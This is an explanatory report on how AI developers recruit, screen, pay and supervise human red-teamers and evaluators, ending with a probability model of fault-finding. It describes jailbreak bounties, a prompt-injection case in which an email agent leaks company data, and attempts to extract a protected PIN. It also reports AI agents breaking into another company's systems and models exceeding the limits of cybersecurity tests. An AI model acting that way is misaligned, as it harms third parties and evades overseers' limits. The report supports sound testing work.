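# Scaling the pool of human red-teamers and evaluators for AI without losing quality

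## Who tests AI systems, and what counts as good testing

AI developers rely on people to test their models before release and while the models are in use. Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that the developer can find and fix the fault. Evaluators, or raters, score what the system produces. One person sometimes does both jobs in a single sitting, but the standards for good work differ between them, and so do the effects of adding more workers.

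The term "red team" comes from US military wargames, in which some of the military's own forces played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. Cybersecurity specialists later adopted the term for authorised break-ins. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and adds that the term's meaning is still unsettled for generative AI, where an attack may only involve coaxing a chatbot into a hateful or false answer.

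In a typical case, the AI company Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowd workers early in its work on language models and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Each worker chatted with the model and tried to draw out a harmful answer. The same workers then assessed whether the answers were harmful, so they served as both red-teamers and evaluators.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a purer example of evaluating. It presents 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with a rubric, or written list of scoring criteria, containing thirty yes-or-no items. Physicians read a model's answer to a case and checked it against each item, covering such things as drug doses, laboratory thresholds and safety advice. The score is the number of criteria that the answer meets.

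The difference between red-teaming and evaluation matters when deciding how many people to use, but writers on the subject often blur it. For example, the call for participation for HEARTS (2026), a workshop on scaling human red-teaming at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, calls red-teamers "evaluators" in places.

### The people who do the work

Staff testers are regular employees of the developer and usually understand how models work, though they may find it hard to refuse an assignment or voice concerns in public. Invited specialists work for a limited time. OpenAI sought help from more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, most with a background in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of a company's technology. Contractors work through outsourcing firms for an hourly or per-task wage and usually follow structured guidelines.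 Crowd workers pick up single tasks on platforms such as MTurk and Prolific, often with little expertise at the start. Competition entrants and volunteers attack models at organised events, for prize money or out of interest. More than 2,000 people took part in one such event in 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, where the organisers kept the technical barriers low enough for complete novices.

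*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts these groups by how they are paid, how much expertise the work demands and how close they are to the organiser. The labels are a poor guide to skill at the task, so developers also screen and train the people they find.

### Quality in red-teaming

There is no agreed standard for good red-teaming. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing with participants from universities, government and companies. They generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that it had no established best practices (CSET, 2025). Organizations also differ in what they test for. A company with a commercial product may worry about false answers or banned content, while a national security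 body may care mainly about help with chemical or biological weapons. CSET sees value in being able to say that one system "was red-teamed well" compared with another.

Four measures come closest to allowing such a statement. The first is coverage, the share of a system's faults that the red team finds. It is the most important and the hardest to measure, since nobody has a complete list of the faults. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that a system has none.

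Coverage also depends on what the organisers direct the team to test. In a later survey of red-teaming tools, CSET compares this choice to testing a bank vault, where a team with lockpicks and rope will learn about the building, while one with personnel files will learn whether an employee can be persuaded to open the door. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of attack prompts. They concluded that the practitioners' decisions about which harms to include shape what the tests can reveal.

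In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how much written instructions affect red-teaming results. They ran 22,500 attacks against five models, varying the instructions but keeping the attacker and the attack method fixed. Naming a different area of risk in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect on human red-teamers is unknown. Still, a report of few faults in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as the system.

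The second measure is severity. One reliable way to get dangerous technical help matters more than fifty rude replies, but a count of faults gives every fault the same weight. The attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, also ignores severity, though many reports give it as their headline figure. It is a poor measure of coverage too, because a red-teamer who repeats one working trick a hundred times will have an excellent success rate but will have found only one fault.

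A good report also lets the developer reproduce the fault. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a report is of little use without a record of the red-teamer's prompts, the system's responses and the version tested.

The last measure is the share of reports that describe real faults. Some reports are mistaken because the behaviour they describe breaks no rule, and others duplicate a colleague's earlier finding. Sorting reports into real, duplicate and mistaken ones, called triage, takes skilled reviewers' time, and a red team whose reports are mostly mistaken uses up that time for little return.

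### Quality in evaluating

A score is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. It is reliable if other raters from the same pool would give much the same score. The pool is everyone a developer or its contractors can call on for one kind of testing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid, and a group of raters can be consistently wrong in the same way.

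The medical cases show how hard it is to establish validity. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them against the rubrics. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the thirty criteria, about a third. The eleven AI models in the study met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent, but an AI judge scored them, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The scores also don't establish that the models are better doctors, for two reasons that would remain even if the scorers were perfectly consistent. A list of thirty criteria rewards an answer that mentions many things, while a physician may write only what the patient most needs to hear. Every criterion also carries equal weight, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the score does not distinguish a dangerous omission from a trivial one.

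Reliability is easier to check, but people often confuse it with agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same score (usually corrected for chance matches). In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, physicians gave most conversations a 4 or a 5. They agreed closely on the overall level of quality but could not reliably rank one conversation above another. A developer needs that ranking to choose between two versions of a model.

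A third requirement is that raters do not share a bias. They may all prefer long answers, for example, or all miss an insult that only speakers of a certain dialect would recognise. These errors are the hardest to detect because the raters agree with each other, and disagreement is the usual warning sign.

A rubric helps with some of this, but only some. *ExecRubrics* (2026) draws on earlier research on assessment to make the point that rubrics are not automatically reliable or valid. A criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" still leaves the rater to decide how much certainty is too much. Developers have a few standard remedies:

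- A qualification is a set of checks that a candidate must pass before getting paid work. If the check consists of the same task as the job, it is a work sample.
- Calibration brings raters to a common standard: they score shared examples and discuss where they differed.
- A gold item is a test item with a known answer, which the organisers mix in with the ordinary work to see whether a rater is still paying attention and applying the standard.
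- Adjudication settles a disagreement between raters by a further judgement, usually from someone more expert.

Gold items and adjudication both depend on someone knowing the right answer. When experts disagree, a gold item may test only whether a rater agrees with the person who wrote it.

### What a larger pool changes

A red team's result is the union of what its members find, meaning every distinct fault that at least one of them found. If a team has found twelve faults, a new member may add to the list but cannot shorten it. Weak members can still create work, because somebody has to triage their duplicates and mistakes. If reports arrive faster than staff can read them, a serious fault may sit in the queue behind a hundred false alarms.

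A rating combines the judgements of several people, often as an average or a majority vote, so careless raters can affect it as well as careful ones. Errors that raters make independently tend to cancel out as the pool grows, but errors they share remain. If most raters take a confident tone for a sign of accuracy, a thousand of them will make the same mistake as ten, and the result will look more certain.

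A developer may enlarge a pool of raters to score more outputs without assigning more raters to each one. Each score then depends on who happened to rate that output, and a new rater with a slightly stricter standard will make some outputs look worse than others that are just as good.

How much red-teaming benefits from new members depends on how common the necessary skill is. In an appendix of research questions to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked what sorts of skills it takes to undermine AI systems, "and what is the distribution of those skills?" They also asked how far these skills overlap with those needed to build AI systems. If very few people have the skill, recruiting widely mainly helps to find those few, and most recruits will add little. If the skill is common or quick to teach, each recruit will help, at least until they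 all start finding the same faults. The report left these questions open, as well as whether red-teaming can catch most serious vulnerabilities at all.

### Why developers want more people

Part of the demand for testing comes from the number of models and versions. CSET points out that a red-teaming exercise captures a model's state at one moment, and that a change to the model or its safeguards can alter the result. Keeping results current therefore requires retesting.

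Red-teaming also needs people who speak different languages, and having an English-speaking team work longer hours does not meet that need. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, most collections of attack prompts are in English and miss harms that speakers of other languages would notice. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one response, a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural bias that was organised from Singapore and covered nine countries and languages.

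The same goes for specialist fields. It took 141 physicians to build the Chinese medical cases, which span 36 specialties. Sometimes the relevant expertise is personal experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tested AI systems for bias against their own group, using stereotypes about *jibangdae*, South Korea's provincial universities. They drew on discrimination they had experienced or feared to write prompts that an outsider would have struggled to invent. The work also left them more distressed and with a lower regard for their group, and a count of the faults they found does not measure that harm.

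Agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools, require more setup for each test. In one scenario from CSET's survey, an attacker hides instructions for an office assistant that can read and send email, and the assistant passes private company data to the attacker. To test this, a tester first has to recreate the mail account, the documents and the attacker's message.

Companies have to fit red-teaming into a short period. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes it as competing with other work for time and attention within product release cycles. A developer that cannot move the release date can only test more by adding people or automating.

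### What automation leaves to people

Developers and researchers also use many automated tools to test AI systems. Of the 228 red-teaming works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 were manual. Zhang and colleagues note that automation is cheap and fast, spares people from disturbing material, and can repeat the same tests across many systems. The scale of some evaluations is another reason to automate them. Zheng and colleagues used an AI judge to make 825,000 yes-or-no decisions, covering eleven models, 2,500 medical cases and thirty criteria.

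But people still have to decide what the automated attacker should look for, and the experiment with instructions suggests that this decision matters nearly as much as the choice of model under test. They also have to check the automated judge. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly, and found that more than half of those 18 included AI scorers. None of the documentation discussed how reliable the scores were, and none of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring.

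AI judges can do fairly well when researchers check them against people. In *DischargeBench*, the AI judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This result favours automation, but matching the physicians is a modest achievement because they could not reliably rank the conversations. Their unreliability also limits what the comparison can show about the AI judge.

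Zhang and colleagues argue that automated red-teaming cannot fully replace people because some harms depend on local context. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with content moderation, where automated filters removed pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech in Myanmar. The analogy is reasonable, but it is not a comparison of human and automated red teams, and automated attackers have improved since they wrote in early 2025. The case for having people set the aims and check the results is stronger than the case that people will always be better attackers.

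The HEARTS workshop, held in Barcelona in April 2026, was about how to expand human red-teaming without wearing out the people who do it. Its organisers, who came from universities, Google, Microsoft and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, wrote that it "remains unclear" how to meet organisations' demand for red-teaming while protecting red-teamers' expertise and well-being. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, their summary of the workshop (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), lists some things that might help: libraries of scenarios, suggested roles for red-teamers to adopt, and calibration methods that align automated work with human expertise. These were proposals for participants to develop, and the summary reports no tests of them.

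## How developers recruit, screen and train testers

Developers invite specialists, take open applications, hire general workers, or pay a contractor to keep a workforce ready. A thorough process would check candidates' identity and credentials, interview them or test them with a work sample, train those who pass, give them suitable tasks and monitor the quality of their work. Each check catches only one sort of problem. For example, a passport and a degree can confirm who someone is and what they studied, but not whether they can get a chatbot to produce output it shouldn't.

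### Choosing specialists by invitation

OpenAI began using outside red-teamers in 2022, for its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company had selected them up to that point. Before looking for people, OpenAI's staff consider what the new model may be able to do, how customers are likely to use it and which problems earlier models had. They then write questions for each area of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, they ask whether the model would make an attack faster or cheaper, or let someone with less expertise carry it out.

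These questions determine whom to invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the danger of a model acting on its own or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people, so it needed testers with other backgrounds. People with similar lives are likely to overlook the same faults, so the mix of education, gender, age, location and languages also matters, and it may change from one model to the next.

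Invitation works well when the expertise is rare and visible. A developer can read a virologist's publications before getting in touch, for example. Those publications are good evidence of knowledge about viruses but little evidence of the patience or cunning needed to get round a model's safeguards, and Ahmad and colleagues describe no trial task that would test this. Invitations also tend to go to people whom the staff or their contacts have heard of. Someone who has spent two years breaking chatbots under a pseudonym might be a better attacker but never be invited.

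Credentials are no safer a guide to judging than to attacking, as the physicians' unreliable rankings in *DischargeBench* showed.

Staff choose the areas of testing first, so they may direct the specialists to the wrong ones. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting outsiders widen or change the areas, and by giving them open-ended instructions when the aim is to discover new risks. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which a team working through a list of banned topics could easily have missed.

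Many specialists also do research or run businesses in the field they are testing, so early access to a model gives them a head start on their competitors. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say it needs addressing. Checking specialists' qualifications won't reveal these outside interests, so the developer has to ask about them separately.

The supply of suitable specialists may shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary of the white paper, acknowledges that people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. OpenAI had already asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. An amateur could read such a protocol without noticing that a crucial step was wrong. Expertise matters more for evaluators, whose job is to recognise faults, than for red-teamers,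 who can find a fault without understanding it as long as somebody else recognises it later.

### From 800 applications to 85 reports

Anthropic took open applications for a test of two filters that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter read what users typed and the other read what the model wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in unusual detail. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, in which outsiders earn money by reporting security flaws. Anthropic set ten questions that the system should refuse to answer and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on nearly all harmful questions in an area.

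About 800 people applied. On the application form, Anthropic asked about their jailbreaking experience and included some open-ended questions. It had its own model Claude 3 Opus grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. The company invited 405 people, all but six of them through the application page. That is about half of the applicants, so the screening was fairly mild.

A form like this can weed out applicants who make little effort and those who openly say they want to do harm. It is less useful for judging skill. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, as part-timers and hobbyists, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters, and most of those invited claimed some experience. But anyone can tick the box for full-time hunter, and a chatbot can write a thoughtful paragraph on ethics. Sharma and colleagues mention no trial attack on a practice model, a work sample that would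 have been much harder to fake.

Many of the people accepted did very little. Anthropic counted participants as active if they sent the system at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times, which a keen attacker could do in an afternoon. Only an estimated 183 of the 405 met that threshold, so 183 is a fairer figure for the size of the red team.

The programme received 113 reports, so at least 70 of the active participants submitted nothing. HackerOne's staff marked 17 reports as not applicable. Anthropic removed nine more for attacking the wrong subject and two that the sender had replaced with a newer version. That left 85, so about a quarter of the reports took time to handle but didn't add to the results.

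Anthropic also had to estimate the hours worked. It counted the blocks of time in which each person sent queries, and based the length of a block on a survey of 69 participants. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours for each active participant at the central estimate. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the low end of the range, although Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

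A high dropout rate does little harm in a bounty programme. Most of the money goes to successful attackers, so someone who accepts an invitation and never logs in costs the organiser almost nothing. Anthropic could therefore be lenient about whom it invited. Its main reason for caution was that it was inviting strangers to practise getting weapons information out of a model. It chose ten questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous. A project that relies on ratings needs to be more selective, because careless raters affect the scores.

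### Interviews by AI

Developers also get testers from talent brokers, companies that find specialists and hire them out for AI training and evaluation. The best known include Mercor, Surge and micro1. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that applicants do a video interview with an AI avatar. The software analyses the technical depth of their answers, counts hesitations and words per minute, and is supposed to infer from rhythm and pronunciation how logically they think.

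An interview can expose applicants who lack the expertise they claim, such as a supposed tax lawyer who cannot explain a tax. An AI interviewer also lets a broker see thousands of applicants without employing hundreds of recruiters, which helps when a client wants a large team within a week. However, speaking pace is a doubtful measure for a job that is mostly reading and writing. It may count against people interviewing in their second or third language, whom developers need for multilingual testing. Applicants also trade advice online about how to pass, and their results will depend more on preparation as they learn more about the scoring.

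Brokers keep a good deal of information about the people they interview. According to Bianet, a security breach that led to lawsuits against Mercor in April 2026 exposed recorded interviews and facial biometrics. Such records could help confirm that a remote worker is the same person who passed the interview, which is a concern with remote work, but they aren't evidence that the person does the work well.

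Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, a rate Bianet compares with admission to an Ivy League university. A low acceptance rate does not guarantee quality, because a company can reject many applicants without rejecting the right ones.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a broker, 1,000 of them would do good work, and the broker accepts 150. The acceptance rate is 1.5 percent however well the broker chooses. About 15 of the 150 will be good if the interview is no better than random selection, and all of them will be if it is perfect.

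The acceptance rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to the interview. Applying online is easy, so a well-paid remote job attracts many unsuitable people, and a broker can only take on as many as its clients have work for. If Mercor advertised more widely and hired the same number of people, its acceptance rate would fall while the quality of its workforce stayed the same. A more useful figure would be the correlation between interview scores and the quality of later work, as judged by people who had not seen the scores.

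### Instructions, training and assignments

New testers need to know what to look for and how to report it. Ahmad and colleagues describe instructions that may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the testing software and the areas of greatest concern. Red-teamers then record their prompts and the model's answers, categorize each finding, rate its risk on a scale and note the reasons for the rating. Two people may rate the same danger differently, and these notes help developers see why.

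The choice of software affects who can do the work. OpenAI has given some red-teamers access to the model through a programming interface, which suits people who can write code to send many prompts. Others have used the ordinary product, so that they test what a customer would see, or a special platform that shows several answers side by side. A historian who is good at spotting propaganda but can't code may do excellent work in the ordinary product and be useless with the programming interface.

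The usefulness of testers' findings also depends on which version of the model they receive, and a developer can't correct for this by hiring better testers. Testing an early version without safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but some of the findings will be out of date by the time the company releases it. Findings from the finished product will be relevant but may come too late to prevent harm.

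These instructions tell people how to do the work, but training also involves somebody checking that the newcomer has understood. Scale AI, a contractor that supplies human labour to AI companies, runs a red-team centre in Southlake, Texas. Its job advertisement for a middle manager there, *Area Manager, Red Team*, lists training sessions for new workers among the manager's duties, along with guidance on content policy and "quality calibration". The advertisement shows that Scale treats training as part of somebody's job, but it is weak evidence of how much training people get, because it lists only intended duties.

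Newcomers can have a much worse experience on projects that grow quickly. One freelance communications expert told Bianet that her introduction to a broker's project for a leading AI laboratory was isolating and offered little human guidance. The number of workers then tripled, the rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. If her account of this one project is accurate, the new raters had little chance to learn a common standard, however well the broker had chosen them.

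At Scale, the area manager assigns trained testers to projects that request staff, based on the testers' skills and availability and the project's needs. A good manager will notice, for example, that someone who struggles with video is excellent at getting software agents to misbehave. This depends on the manager knowing the testers, which gets harder as their number grows.

OpenAI assigned people more mechanically for the study in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which concerned how a model should prioritize conflicting instructions. For instance, a company that builds a product on the model might tell it never to reveal a PIN, and the red-teamer, playing an ordinary user, would try to get the PIN anyway. The 127 red-teamers worked remotely in the United States. Their education ranged from a high-school diploma to a doctorate, about half had a bachelor's degree, and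 their fields varied widely.

Workers attacked 19 types of task across three versions of the system: the original model, a retrained one, and the retrained one with a monitor checking its answers. Each worker attacked ten combinations of task and system but never the same type of task twice, so no one could reuse a trick on the same type of task with another system. Most combinations had 17 people working on them, which gave the researchers many independent attempts at each.

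Guo and colleagues could use such a varied group partly because the results were easy to check. Short computer programs determined whether the model had broken the rule in each task, and workers could see that the PIN was on the screen without knowing any chemistry. When a developer can define success this clearly, it can recruit from many more people than it can for questions about nerve agents.

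### Paying for results

Developers can use pay to keep selecting testers after recruitment, since it encourages successful testers to stay and others to leave. Guo and colleagues paid every worker a base rate and added a bounty for each combination of task and system. The bounty was $30 per assigned worker, or $510 for 17 workers, and was shared by everyone who succeeded against that target.

If only one of the 17 succeeded, that person earned the whole $510, but if six did, they got $85 each. The scheme paid most for succeeding where others had failed. It also gave people a reason not to share their methods, since each person who copied one took a portion of the reward. Guo and colleagues wanted to discourage sharing because it would make individuals look more capable than they were.

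Secrecy among red-teamers is better suited to measuring how hard a system is to break than to finding its faults. If one red-teamer discovers a new type of attack, a developer would usually want the other 16 to build on it, but under this scheme they would hear about it too late. A developer that wants to do both could keep red-teamers apart at first, record their individual results and then let them share their methods.

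The workers succeeded on 36.2 percent of their tasks against the original model, 11.7 percent against the retrained one, and 7.1 percent when the monitor was added. They averaged about 33 attempts per task against the first system, 52 against the second and 43 against the third. Guo and colleagues take the higher numbers as a sign of greater effort. That is plausible, but people who succeed early have little reason to continue, so a harder target would probably draw more attempts under any payment scheme. The study had no comparison group on ordinary pay, so it cannot show how much the bounty helped.

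Anthropic's bounty had a different weakness, in its grading. For each of the ten questions, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards write several answers, and made a rubric from their main points. An AI grader then checked how many of those points appeared in the answer a red-teamer had extracted. Red-teamers earned money for a question only if their answer scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. They learned which of their answers had passed, and could usually revise a report once.

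Nobody answered all ten questions to that standard. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. They then read high-scoring reports themselves and found that many had been scored as more dangerous than they were. Some red-teamers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had written answers so long that they were bound to match many points in the rubric. The researchers concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system and that the red-teamers had found this weakness.

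Anthropic had selected the attackers for their skill at getting round rules, so they understandably exploited the rule that determined their pay. Any developer that pays red-teamers by result should expect this and have a person read the winning entries before counting them. Human reading would also have helped to catch dangerous answers that scored badly because they were worded in unexpected ways.

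One report did appear to beat the filters completely. Anthropic investigated and found that a programming mistake had let the system keep sending a little text after the filter had flagged it. This was not the type of flaw the bounty was for, but the company needed to know about it. A triage process that only checked whether the report met the terms of the bounty might have discarded it.

Anthropic paid participants a total of $95,000, including a small amount for answering surveys. Based on its estimate of the hours worked, this is about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty in the estimate. Individual pay varied widely, since it depended on success and many active participants never submitted a report. The programme was cheap for the company partly because participants bore most of the risk of failure.

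### Supervision and removal

Once testers start work, a developer can judge them by their output, which is better evidence than any application form. Anthropic required red-teamers to submit their message IDs. For the more successful reports, it used the IDs to retrieve the original exchange and grade it again. This protects against invented or altered evidence, but it can't show whether someone spent 20 hours on an unpromising part of the system, or what faults a better attacker would have found there.

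Scale relies more on managers. According to the Scale AI advertisement, each area manager oversees about 30 to 45 workers, including two to four campaign leads, who each run a team on a particular job. The manager holds weekly individual feedback sessions, writes performance records with help from the campaign leads, and draws up improvement plans for people who are doing badly. The manager also arranges timecards and leave with an outside partner, HireArt. This suggests that at least some of the workers are not Scale's direct employees. Applicants for the manager's job need at least two years' experience in red-teaming, trust and safety, or a closely related field.

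In weekly conversations with red-teamers, managers can find problems that a score doesn't show. A red-teamer whose results are falling may be bored, distressed by the material, or mistaken about a change in policy. The manager can move a bored red-teamer to another project, or explain the policy to one who misunderstood it. But managers can also misjudge performance, because someone who submits many easy findings may look more productive than someone who spends a month on a single serious one.

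This kind of supervision also requires the number of managers to grow in proportion to the workforce. At Scale's ratio, a pool of 1,000 would need 22 to 33 area managers with experience that is in short supply. A manager who met with each of 45 people for half an hour a week would spend more than 22 hours a week in those meetings alone. A contractor under pressure to grow will be tempted to give each manager more workers or replace the meetings with a dashboard.

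Large broker projects appear to have gone further in that direction. Workers on the project that Bianet describes feared losing their place over one badly rated task. Quick removal gets rid of careless workers, but it also gets rid of careful ones if the rubric has just changed or the reviewer has made a mistake, and a worker with no way to appeal can't correct the error. Those who remain may learn to guess what the reviewer wants, which improves agreement without improving the ratings.

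### Specialist organisations

Some testing requires a whole team with its own methods and software, so developers also turn to the few organisations that specialise in evaluating advanced AI. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes for AI safety and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as testers of its o3 model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a new programme with METR and Apollo Research again, along with Transluce and Goodfire.

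The teams are small. Apollo Research is committing six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement to spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will analyse models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour.

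An earlier investigation shows how few such people are available for the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit organisation had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time or more staff would have reduced that dependence, but with three people and six days, much of the evidence would otherwise have gone unanalysed.

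Funding is one obstacle to expanding the pool of evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that suddenly have to meet demands from the largest AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the work and what business model could support it. Evaluators will depend on the companies they judge if developers pay them, while donors or governments would have to keep up with an industry that spends far more than they do.

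The evaluators also can't expand by letting anyone sign up, as HackerOne can. Apollo's staff need to know how developers train models and how to design experiments on those models, and the companies they examine want to hire people with the same skills. A new employee without that background would need close supervision from one of the few who have it.

Developers screen these organisations too, which can reduce their independence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the assessment teams and can choose which OpenAI staff they speak to. Some vetting is reasonable, since the assessors will see unreleased models and confidential code. But a developer that can reject individuals could, in principle, also exclude its most awkward critics.

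Outside researchers have complained about access as well. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. A talented evaluator with limited access may find less than an ordinary one who can question anyone at the company about anything.

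Besides technical skill and independence, a testing organisation needs to be able to contain the models it tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. The testers had sometimes lowered the safeguards on purpose to measure what the models could do. A developer choosing a partner for such work therefore has to inspect the partner's test environment as closely as its researchers' qualifications, which further reduces the number of suitable partners.

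### The missing numbers

Anthropic has published more about its recruitment than the others, including how many people applied, were invited and became active. Ahmad and colleagues give no comparable figures for OpenAI's specialists, such as how many declined an invitation or stopped before the end. Scale's advertisement does not mention how the company chooses the workers the area manager will supervise. Guo and colleagues describe their workers' education and pay but do not describe any entry test or training.

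If 127 people had each attacked ten targets in the OpenAI study, they would have produced 1,270 results, but Guo and colleagues report 804. Their description of the experiment does not explain the difference. The researchers may have excluded some results, or some workers may have dropped out. If those who dropped out were mostly the weaker attackers, the success rates are too high for the group as a whole.

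The most useful figure would be a comparison of people's scores at entry with their later performance. Anthropic had nearly all the data it needed to make one, because it had graded each applicant for skill and effort, asked about their experience, and recorded the best result each tester achieved. Sharma and colleagues show the application scores and the results separately, but they do not report whether people with high scores did better or whether full-time bounty hunters beat hobbyists. Such a comparison would have been better evidence than an acceptance rate, though not conclusive, since Anthropic invited only the higher scorers and could not see how the weakest applicants would have performed.

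OpenAI's study could also have shown how much the workers differed in ability, which a developer planning to double its red team would want to know. Guo and colleagues designed the bounty so that sharing would not distort their picture of individual ability, but they report the results only by system. The published success rates imply about 148 successful attacks across the three systems. A few gifted people may have made most of them, or dozens of ordinary ones may have made two or three each.

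## What statistics predicts when a pool grows

Probability theory can show how much a larger pool would help if OpenAI's successful attacks came from a few people, and how much if they came from many, but it can't determine which was the case. It can also show when extra evaluators make a score more accurate and when they only make it look that way.

### The chance of finding a fault

Take one fault in a model, and suppose that red-teamer number i finds it with probability pᵢ. The probability that this person misses it is 1 − pᵢ. If the red-teamers work independently, the probability that all n of them miss it is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. The pool finds the fault in every other case, so

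P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Statisticians shorten this to 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means "multiply together for every i".

Suppose a developer can hire 100 novices who each have a 0.02 chance of finding the fault. All of them miss it with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the pool finds it about 87 percent of the time. Five specialists with a 0.3 chance each all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so they find it about 83 percent of the time. One specialist is about as likely to find this fault as 18 novices together. A developer that hired both groups would find it about 98 percent of the time.

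Adding novices doesn't help find a fault that requires knowledge they lack. Each novice's pᵢ is 0, so each multiplies the chance that everyone misses the fault by 1 − pᵢ = 1, which leaves it unchanged. The five specialists may still find the fault 83 percent of the time.

A developer can't easily tell a probability of zero from a very small one. If each novice has a 0.005 chance of finding a fault, all 100 will miss it 61 percent of the time, so their failure is weak evidence that novices can't find it. A pool of 1,000 such novices would find it 99 percent of the time. The case for recruiting ten times as many people therefore depends on whether the probability is zero or just very small, which the results from the first 100 usually can't show.

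### How well the formula fits real searches

Designers of ordinary software also send people to look for faults, and they have counted the results for decades. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies in which people looked for features of a program that would confuse its users. They used a simpler version of the formula, in which everyone has the same chance of finding every problem:

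Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Here N is the total number of problems, λ (lambda) is the probability that an average person finds an average problem, and i is now the number of people. The curve fitted most of the studies closely for pools of up to 15 people. The average λ was 0.31, and at that value five people would find 84 percent of the problems.

One of the studies compared three groups of evaluators on the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. A typical non-specialist found 22 percent of them, a usability specialist 41 percent, and a "double specialist", who also knew this kind of interface, 60 percent. As each group grew, the number of problems found levelled off at 12 for the non-specialists and at 16 for both specialist groups. This is consistent with some problems being very hard to see without training, but the non-specialist curve used only the first 15 of the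 31 non-specialists, and the rest may have found more.

An average λ can hide such problems. Suppose each red-teamer has a 0.6 chance of finding any fault in the easy half of a model's faults and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average is 0.3, so the simple formula predicts 83 percent coverage for five people. Their true coverage is just under 50 percent, and adding people with the same blind spot will never raise it above 50 percent.

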